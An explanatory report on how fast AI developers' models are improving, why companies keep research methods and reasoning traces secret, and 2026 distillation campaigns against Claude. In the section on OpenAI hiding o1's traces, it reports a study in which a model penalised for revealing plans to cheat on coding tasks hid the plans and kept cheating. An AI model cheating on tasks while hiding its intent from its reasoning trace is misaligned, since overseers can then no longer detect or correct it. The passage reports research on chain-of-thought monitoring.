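# Competitive secrecy about methods that speed up AI research

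## What AI research acceleration is and what outsiders can see of it

AI R&D acceleration is the rate at which an AI developer's models improve, relative to the rate in an earlier reference period. A developer whose models gained twice as much in the past year as in the year before has an acceleration of two. More computing power, more staff or a new training method can each produce acceleration, so the number doesn't measure how much of it comes from AI systems doing research work.

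AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so yields more capable models. In some economic models, automated AI research could compress many years of progress into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study. Current evidence is more modest. Cunningham (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimated that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated that the developer Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (AP, 2026).

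### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. Developers begin building one with pretraining, in which they run a huge amount of text and code through a neural network and adjust the network until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence.

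The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, software or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness (the software around the model) lets it apply the knowledge to a job. A model's training recipe is the combination of data, architecture, algorithms, settings and compute (processing power) behind it.

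Many current models write out steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A rival that collects a model's outputs can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation has gone furthest in writing code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Claude also runs experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. In one recurring test, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times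 as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real-world training speedup, since it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves.

Staff also have to monitor large training runs for signs of failure, and they intervene by rule of thumb. Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI does this job. Anthropic describes a related case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. Deciding which problems are worth the effort is still mostly a human task.

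### Three meanings of "speedup"

The debugging case is an example of *task speedup*, which is how much faster a single job gets done. Assuming eight-hour days, the speedup is between eightfold and twelvefold. *Research output* is the amount of useful work a researcher or company completes in a month, counting the time taken up by delays and meetings. *Model progress* is how fast the models improve, and AI R&D acceleration refers only to this. People regularly quote a figure for one of the three as if it measured another.

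Research output is the hardest to measure. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, argued that under standard economic assumptions the same figure still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher achieves. Companies also ask employees how much AI speeds up their own work, a measure called self-reported uplift. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was a factor of about four.

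A claim that AI makes employees four times more productive can mean different things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict version, called "serial labor acceleration". At a factor of four, the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having no AI tools but technical staff who fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. An employee who answers a poll may mean something much looser.

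The three quantities can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that testing one idea takes ten working days. The researcher spends four days writing and debugging code, one day choosing the idea and reading the results, and five days waiting while the experiment runs on the company's chips. If an AI tool makes the coding ten times faster, those four days become 0.4, the whole cycle takes 6.4 days, and the researcher gets through ideas 1.56 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave six days, so no coding tool could raise the gain above 1.67 times. The steps that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. This happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code.

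Model progress speeds up less than research does, because part of it comes from larger training runs, and faster research doesn't make those runs larger. Suppose better methods supply half of each year's improvement and growth in training compute supplies the other half. If a tenfold speedup in coding makes methods arrive 1.56 times as fast, total progress rises to 0.5 × 1.56 + 0.5 = 1.28 times the old rate.

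The example is harsh in one respect, since it leaves the researcher idle for five days. A real one would use the time to choose the next experiment more carefully or to design a smaller one, so that labour partly stands in for compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for this with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour and experiment compute count equally:

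progress in methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays fixed and labour rises tenfold, methods improve √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If methods account for half of model progress, models then improve about 2.1 times as fast. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of model progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup in methods. "Labour" here covers everything researchers do, including judgment, so a tenfold gain on coding alone is much less than a tenfold gain in labour. Cotra also expects the labour requirement to rise over time, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner.

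The gap between 1.28 and 2.1 reflects a dispute about how easily extra labour can replace chips. On the strictest bottleneck views, faster labour should have made little difference while compute grew at its old rate. Davidson takes the recent doubling at Anthropic as evidence against those views, but still thinks it plausible that compute will limit progress later.

### How to measure model progress

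To say that models are improving twice as fast, one needs a scale, and two kinds recur throughout the debate.

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is a model's average error in predicting the next token, or piece of text, in writing it has not seen before. Raschka illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, 0.9 gives 0.11, and 1 gives zero. Log-perplexity is the average of these errors over every token in a long test text, so lower is better. The test text has to stay fixed and out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI used a sample of its own code.

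A capabilities index instead measures what finished models can do. Any one benchmark, or standard test, covers a narrow range of skills and stops being informative once models score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Two models can then be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scored everything else relative to those two (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Anthropic's internal version is the AECI. On either index, "twice as fast" means gaining twice as many points per year.

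The two scales can give very different results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL, which log-perplexity leaves out entirely. Log-perplexity is also awkward for comparing companies, because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises this objection, though it generally welcomes the measure. An index omits whatever its benchmarks don't test.

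### What outsiders can and cannot observe

Anyone can test a released model, and organisations such as METR do so systematically, though *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models are getting harder to measure. Benchmark scores form long public series that can reveal a change of pace but explain it poorly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup around the time reasoning models appeared, but within the same few months developers had also expanded RL and begun to spend more compute on each answer. One of the four measures, based on a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

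Outsiders can read the papers that companies choose to publish, and can look for signs of a faster pace in open contests and in records of discoveries in mathematics or computer security. Company statements are the only public source for much of what happens inside the companies, but they come from an interested party. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that Anthropic's figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

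The first kind of hidden evidence is internal models, which staff can use but the public cannot. The disclosure lag is the time between a company starting to use an advance internally and outsiders being able to observe it. Anthropic's charts show Mythos Preview twice, once when staff gained access and again at its release. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that for a model that never reaches the public, the date most employees got access may be the only way to place it on a timeline.

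Outsiders also don't know how much training compute each project uses. They can estimate a company's total from public sources, but without the breakdown they cannot easily tell whether an improvement came from a better method or a bigger training run. Experiment logs, which outsiders also lack, would give real figures for the time researchers spend coding and waiting for chips, in place of the invented ones in the ten-day example. Outsiders see almost nothing of failed ideas either, so they cannot distinguish a company that tries five times as many ideas and finds twice as many good ones from one whose researchers have become better at choosing.

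Selected outsiders see some of this material. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys at Anthropic. The public usually gets a redacted version, with confidential material removed. Anthropic showed METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and published another, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Chan and colleagues accept that commercial sensitivity may justify giving some measurements only to auditors or key officials.

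Competition is a large part of why developers withhold information. When Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, he conceded that they gave competitors a clearer view of where the company stood. Developers therefore often have the most reason to withhold the evidence that is most useful for judging acceleration. The public record may understate acceleration because it leaves out the newest models and best methods, but it may also overstate it because companies choose which successes to announce and keep their failures out of sight.

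## Why developers keep faster research methods secret

A research method costs far more to find than to copy. A developer may run hundreds of failed experiments before finding a change to its training recipe that works, while a rival that hears about the change only has to repeat the successful experiment. The rival can then sell a comparable model without having paid for the search. Companies therefore look for ways to delay copying, but patents, the best-known legal option, work badly for research methods.

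A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to use an invention for a fixed period, in return for publishing how it works. Competitors can then learn the method from the patent, and the owner has to catch anyone who uses it without permission. Such use is hard to detect when training happens inside private data centres and the finished model gives few clues to how its developer made it. The legal scholar Tabrez Ebrahim, cited by the litigator Sarah Tishler in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, considers AI inventions "even more difficult to reverse engineer" than ordinary software.

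Most developers rely on trade secrets. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Protection requires no application and has no expiry date, but it ends once the information becomes generally known. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and source code, partly because of the shortcomings of patents and copyright.

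Manufacturers held a similar view long before the current AI industry existed. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) surveyed managers of US manufacturing research labs in 1994. Of the 3,240 labs sampled, 1,478 replied, a response rate of 54% after ineligible labs were removed. The analysis left out the smallest firms. For each means of protection, managers estimated the share of their lab's recent innovations that it had effectively shielded from competitors. The averages were as follows.

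| Means of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Lead time (being first to market) | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Manufacturing capability | 45.6% | 43.0% |
| Sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |

A training method is a process in this sense, because customers buy the model and never see the method. Patents were least effective at protecting processes, which Cohen and colleagues found unsurprising because infringement is harder to detect when a process is used out of public view. The managers sought patents on 49% of new products but only 31% of new processes. When asked about the last invention they had chosen not to patent, 24% of managers said their main reason was the amount of information a patent discloses. One chemical company executive wondered whether a patent would "teach our competitors and give the shop away".

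Reliance on secrecy had also grown, though Cohen and colleagues could not explain why. In a 1983 survey, secrecy ranked among the two best protections for processes in 12 of 33 comparable industries, and by 1994 it did so in 31. Their percentages count innovations without weighing their value, so a firm whose patents protect a tenth of its inventions might still earn most of its profits because of those patents. Managers in Japan who answered the same questions, however, rated secrecy the *least* effective of the main protections. The argument about processes applies to AI better than the exact percentages do.

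### The compounding value of a faster research method

Most inventions improve a product, but a method that speeds up research also brings later discoveries forward, so it is worth more than its immediate effect suggests.

Unlike an ordinary efficiency gain, a faster research method keeps adding to a developer's progress. RAND, a US research organisation, estimates that progress in algorithms roughly triples effective compute each year, meaning that a developer gets three times as much out of the same chips. At that rate, a trick that makes training 30% more efficient provides a one-time gain of a little under three months of ordinary progress (12 × ln 1.3 / ln 3 ≈ 2.9). A method that makes all of a developer's progress 30% faster adds 3.6 months of ordinary progress in the first year and another 3.6 in the second.

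Suppose two rival companies start level, and one has a method that speeds up its research by 30%. If the method stays secret for a year, that company makes 12 × 1.3 = 15.6 months of progress, measured at the old pace, while its rival makes 12. Its lead is 3.6 months. If the method instead leaks after three months and the rival adopts it at once, both companies then move at the faster pace, and the lead stops growing at 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 months. At the faster pace, that puts the rival about three weeks behind.

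These calculations leave out later discoveries. Suppose that every three months' worth of progress also yields a discovery that raises a company's pace by a further 10%, and that both companies keep these discoveries secret. The company that already has a secret method makes its first such discovery after 2.3 months, while its rival takes 3. By the end of the year, the first company has made six of these discoveries and its rival has made four. The table shows the first company's lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace.

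| | Method leaks after three months | Method stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| No further discoveries | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Further discoveries of 10% each | 1.6 | 5.9 |

In both rows, the rival without the method would reach the leader's year-end position 3.6 months after the leader. Compounding changes how much progress is made in those months.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption about further discoveries is generous, since even the slower company ends the year working 46% faster than it began. The effect would be weaker if, as Cotra expects, researchers use up the easier ideas first, or if they lack chips for experiments. A real rival would also need time to make the leaked method work in its own systems, so a leak would hurt the leader somewhat less than the table implies.

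Secrecy also affects rivals' prospects. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assuming that improvements in hardware and algorithms reach everyone. According to the paper, catching up could slow substantially if a leading company kept its own improvements from spreading, but it would still happen eventually as long as some progress remained shared.

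An AI model that is good at research is itself a faster research method, and selling access to it gives competitors the same advantage. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes this as a powerful incentive to use such models internally. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small, and participants also named factors that work against secrecy, including the pressure to earn revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Companies could compromise by selling a weaker version and keeping the full one in-house.

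### Why a number can be worth hiding

A company could publish how much a method helped while keeping the method itself secret. But the measurement alone can help a competitor in two ways.

Disclosing that a method works shows rivals where to look. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to speed up research, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. A company that tries them in random order will need 5.5 months on average to find the one that works. If a rival announces that automated experiment design has raised its pace by 30%, the company can test that first and finish in a month. The announcement saves it four and a half months on average, even without code or a description of the technique. An honest report of failure also helps, but less, because it rules out only one option.

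The size of the gain also helps competitors decide how much to spend on the problem. A company that expects a 3% improvement may assign two people to it. If the company learns that a rival gained 30%, which by the earlier calculation adds 3.6 months of lead a year, it has reason to assign a whole team and to keep trying after the first attempts fail, when it might otherwise reasonably have given up.

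Competitors learn more from a figure that is detailed and recent. They can learn from a company-wide total that something worked, but not what it was, while a breakdown by technique gives them something close to a list of recommended projects. They learn very little from a figure for a method that every developer already uses. Pachocki's concession that OpenAI's log-perplexity figures helped competitors is therefore plausible, even though the figures describe no training method.

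The incentive for secrecy may be getting stronger. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), leading companies already publish fewer papers about their improvements and could become more secretive if progress comes to depend more on new ideas. A rival that learns a method may then have most of what it needs to catch up, whereas it would remain behind if progress depended mainly on buying chips it couldn't afford.

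### How secrets get out

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can sit on a few well-guarded servers. Research methods are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND points out that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a spy could get them just by going to a party in San Francisco.

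Much of the knowledge leaves with staff who change jobs. Confidentiality agreements can stop a researcher from passing on particular files or figures, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they do not stop the spread of tacit expertise and general insights. Trade-secret law lets workers use their general knowledge, skill and experience in their next job. A researcher who has kept no documents from the old employer may still know which approaches are worth trying.

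California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has a strong public policy against non-compete agreements, which employers elsewhere sometimes use to bar staff from joining a competitor for a set time. Many other jurisdictions also let a company argue that a former employee will be unable to avoid using its secrets in a similar new job. A California court refused to adopt this doctrine, called inevitable disclosure, in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), reasoning that it would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another California court held that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation, so an employer there has to show that somebody acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly.

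Rivals may also find the method themselves. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) treats this as the main weakness of secrecy compared with patents, since a patent still protects its owner when another firm makes the same discovery. Independent discovery seems especially likely in AI, where competing teams read the same papers, hire from the same small group of people and work on similar problems. If they all use AI to test ideas faster, they should rediscover one another's methods sooner.

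Once a single developer publishes a method, every other developer can use it, and nobody can claim it as a trade secret, because the law does not protect information that is already known. Executives told Cohen and colleagues that their companies sometimes published part of an invention to stop anyone else from patenting it, and kept the rest secret.

The developers with the fewest chips have particular reason to seek out efficient methods. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a year than the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies that spend so much less try to make up the difference by using their compute more efficiently.

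Methods can also leak through theft. In 2023, an intruder obtained details of AI development inside OpenAI, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites as evidence that even closed systems leak. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes security for algorithmic secrets as probably more neglected than security for model weights.

### Trade-secret lawsuits

Companies have sued to slow some of these leaks. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the shortage of other legal protections for AI technology. The main lawsuit between two AI developers has so far gone against the company that sued.

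Elon Musk's company xAI said that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. It accused one of them, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code to a personal device. It sued Li in August 2025 and OpenAI the following month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI but had not shown any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

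xAI had earlier obtained an order barring Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that Li no longer held its confidential material. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, which, as Beck Reed Riden notes, made it hard for xAI to argue later that OpenAI had used what Li took.

xAI filed an amended complaint in March, and Lin dismissed it on 15 June without leave to try again. The new version treated questions about a candidate's past projects as an attempt to obtain secrets. Lin considered them a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), and warned that the opposite view could make employers liable whenever they asked about earlier work. In July xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*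 (2026) reports. On the same day OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued to discourage staff from joining its rival (Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026) describes the motion). If that was the purpose, the suit could have slowed the movement of knowledge even though xAI lost.

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the stolen material, which is difficult when even a model's builders cannot trace an ability back to a particular piece of code. Courts have accepted indirect evidence in other industries. WeRide, a self-driving car company, won an order against a competitor in 2019 after an expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the driving abilities the competitor displayed only ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. Beck Reed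 Riden suggests that AI companies could argue similarly, but acknowledges that a sudden improvement is hard to attribute to theft when the whole field is advancing rapidly. AI R&D acceleration makes this harder still, because fast development looks less suspicious when companies can achieve it honestly.

Going to court is also difficult because a company has to identify its secret precisely enough for the other side to respond, and disclosing a trade secret puts its legal status at risk.

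Apple has fared better against OpenAI, in a dispute about hardware. Its July 2026 complaint alleges that a former employee kept a company laptop and exploited a login bug to download dozens of confidential hardware files (The Irish Times, *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft*, 2026). In October the judge said an injunction was "highly likely" (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026), and the trial is due in July 2027 (AppleInsider, *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027*, 2026). OpenAI in turn alleges that one of its own former employees gave Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product. These cases concern allegedly copied files, so they leave open whether a court would stop a researcher from using a training method that he or she simply remembered.

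### How long a secret lasts

Estimates of how far people inside AI companies are ahead of the public are informal. Redwood Research's May 2026 post *How useful is the information you get* treats their lead in knowledge of safety research, model capabilities and algorithms as a matter of months, using two months as its example. It cautions that a month of information is worth more when progress is faster. Company staff gave a similar median answer, but they were only asked informally, and the post says a proper survey would have been better.

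The gap between competing models is a rougher guide. In Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, the researcher Shayne Longpre, citing work by Epoch AI, says that models anyone can download are three to six months behind the best closed ones. The gap can look even shorter after a release. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a comparable model. It found no suggestion that Z.ai had borrowed from Opus.

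A gap between models is a poor measure of how long a method stays secret. Z.ai could match a competitor's results with a different method, without ever learning the one the competitor used. Another company might learn the method within days but lack the chips to use it.

If a secret lasts two to six months, the 30% method from the earlier example would give its owner a lead of 0.6 to 1.8 months, before counting any further discoveries. That lead is modest, but a developer can stay ahead for as long as it finds a new method each time the last one leaks, even if no secret lasts more than six months. Outsiders would then be learning about its older methods.

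### Competitive, security and misuse motives

Developers may keep a research method secret for security reasons as well as commercial advantage. A hostile government might steal it, or a malicious group might use it to build a dangerous model with fewer resources. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* attributes the growing number of unpublished algorithmic insights to commercial interests, but also argues that governments and developers may need to restrict publication to prevent misuse. RAND treats protecting these insights as both a commercial and a national security matter.

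All of these concerns are reasons to keep a method from the public, but they have different implications for whom else a company should tell. A developer worried only about misuse could share a method with a careful competitor, but one worried about losing its lead would not. A developer worried about theft would tell as few people as possible, whoever they are, because each additional copy is another that could be stolen. The concerns also fade at different times. Once the main rivals have a method, its owner has little commercial reason to hide it, but the danger from malicious users may be as great as before.

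The misuse argument is weak for measurements of acceleration, because nobody can build a weapon from knowing that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before. The security argument is stronger, because a state-backed developer could use a detailed figure to choose research projects, just as a commercial competitor could. But when a company describes its methods in general terms and withholds only the size of their effect, competition is the more likely explanation. The company may also want to avoid scrutiny from regulators, a motive that companies have little reason to admit.

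Calling information a trade secret doesn't show why a company is withholding it, or even that the information is valuable. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, companies often claim trade secrecy for material that may not qualify, and they receive considerable deference when they do. A company's statement that a figure is commercially sensitive is therefore only weak evidence that a competitor could profit from it.

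## Hidden reasoning traces and distillation

Outsiders have evidence besides companies' own claims that reasoning traces are valuable. Developers have trained models on stronger models' traces and published the results, and US companies accuse Chinese competitors of opening thousands of false accounts to collect more traces.

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer gathers a large set of prompts, sends each one to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the resulting trace and answer. The developer usually discards examples that fail a check, such as code that crashes or a mathematical answer that doesn't match the known solution. Finally, it trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the remaining traces and answers.

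Distilling a teacher model into a student closely resembles pretraining, except that the student learns to predict the teacher's response to each prompt. The training aims to lower the student's log-perplexity on those responses. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or training recipe.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. A distiller can also use the teacher model to write practice tasks or grade the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

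A trace teaches more than an answer because it contains the method. Suppose the prompt asks what remainder 7¹⁰⁰ leaves on division by 5. The answer is 1. A student that trains on the answer alone has one token to learn from, and that token is no help with 7¹⁰². A trace might run as follows:

1. Dividing 7 by 5 leaves 2, so powers of 7 leave the same remainders as powers of 2.
2. 2⁴ is 16, which leaves 1, so the remainders repeat every four powers.
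3. 100 is a multiple of 4, so the remainder is 1.

The same steps work for 7¹⁰². The exponent is two more than a multiple of 4, and 2² leaves a remainder of 4. Each step is also small enough for a weaker model to learn to predict. Real traces are much longer and include false starts, so they also give the student model examples of noticing a mistake and trying something else.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models distilled from it. DeepSeek had trained the smaller models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. One of these models, built on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for US high-school students. DeepSeek also trained a base model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement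 learning and without R1's traces, and it solved 47.0%.

Copying a stronger model's reasoning therefore worked much better than learning by trial and error, at least at that size and training budget. DeepSeek didn't report results for a student trained on R1's answers without the traces, so the comparison doesn't show how much the traces themselves helped. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could collect as many complete traces as it wanted, which a competitor usually can't do.

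### OpenAI's decision to hide o1's traces

OpenAI had already decided to keep such material from its competitors. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long trace before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the same AIME exam with one attempt at each, and GPT-4o solved 12%. The announcement included several full traces as demonstrations, but customers would see only a summary written by a model.

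OpenAI gave three reasons for this decision: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It explained only the third in detail. Staff might one day want to read traces for signs that a model was manipulating a user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI could not train its traces to follow company policy or please users. Without that training, the traces might contain text that OpenAI would not want users to see, so the company hid them.

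Some readers suspected that OpenAI's safety argument was mostly a cover for its real aim of stopping competitors from training on the traces. "Cover" is too strong a word, since OpenAI openly named competitive advantage as a reason for hiding them. The software developer Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing such training. He objected to the decision anyway, because customers would pay for reasoning tokens that they could not read.

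The safety argument gives companies good reason not to train reasoning traces to look acceptable, but much weaker reason to hide them. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its trace revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave the plan out of its trace but still cheated at a significant rate. A company that trains traces to look acceptable may therefore lose the warning signs without stopping the behaviour.

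Hiding the traces needs a further justification, because staff can monitor a trace that customers also see. One possible justification is that publishing the traces would create pressure to clean them up. Users would complain if a product displayed insults or dangerous advice, and the easiest remedy would be to train the model not to write such text. This is plausible, but OpenAI could have filtered the traces or given raw ones only to developers who accepted the risk. It did something similar in August 2025, when it released two downloadable models, called gpt-oss, with their raw traces available and advised developers not to show those traces directly to the public.

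Competitors had less to gain from those weaker models' traces than from the traces of OpenAI's best models. Although safety explains why OpenAI wanted to avoid training o1's traces, competition therefore better explains why it hid them from paying developers.

The announcement is hard to interpret even on that point. OpenAI says elsewhere in it that teaching o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them made the model harder to misuse. OpenAI may have taught the rules without scoring the traces for compliance, which would make the two statements consistent, but it didn't explain.

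OpenAI conceded that hiding the traces had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

### What other developers show

OpenAI's competitors were more open at first. Google displayed full traces from its first experimental reasoning model in December 2024. DeepSeek did the same with R1 a month later, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. OpenAI began offering more detailed summaries that month but still withheld the full traces.

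The openness did not last at the US companies. In May 2025 Google replaced the traces of its Gemini models with summaries, and developers who had used the full text to debug their own software complained. Anthropic began summarising its longer traces the same month, with Claude 4.

Anthropic now withholds the raw text of Claude's reasoning. According to its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), customers receive a summary and an encrypted reference, which Claude can use to look up its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent distillation, so its motive is clearer than OpenAI's was in 2024. Google was still guarding Gemini's traces in February 2026, when it reported an attempt to extract them. OpenAI was still guarding its own in October, when the security company Xint announced that it had found a flaw in the protection,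 according to Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026).

Developers of downloadable models such as R1 cannot hide traces in this way, because the user's computer generates them. Outsiders can therefore study complete traces freely, but mostly from models some months behind the best closed ones.

### The accusations of 2026

Three US companies described large distillation campaigns in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee on China of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of disguising the source of its requests, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes OpenAI's allegation in the memo that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically. At about the same time, Google announced that it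 had disrupted attempts to copy Gemini, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make the model reveal its reasoning traces.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with a more detailed account. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

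MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges and focused on coding and using software tools. Moonshot had similar interests, but later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek ran the smallest campaign, which sought step-by-step reasoning and also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Most of the traffic therefore targeted skills that also show in Claude's ordinary output, and hiding the traces only partly protects those skills.

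Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A competitor can evidently begin learning from a model within about a day of its release.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The two periods overlap, so either the campaign expanded very fast or the first count missed much of it. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges in each of Anthropic's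 two public reports.

| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given |
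| SenseTime | not named | no count given |

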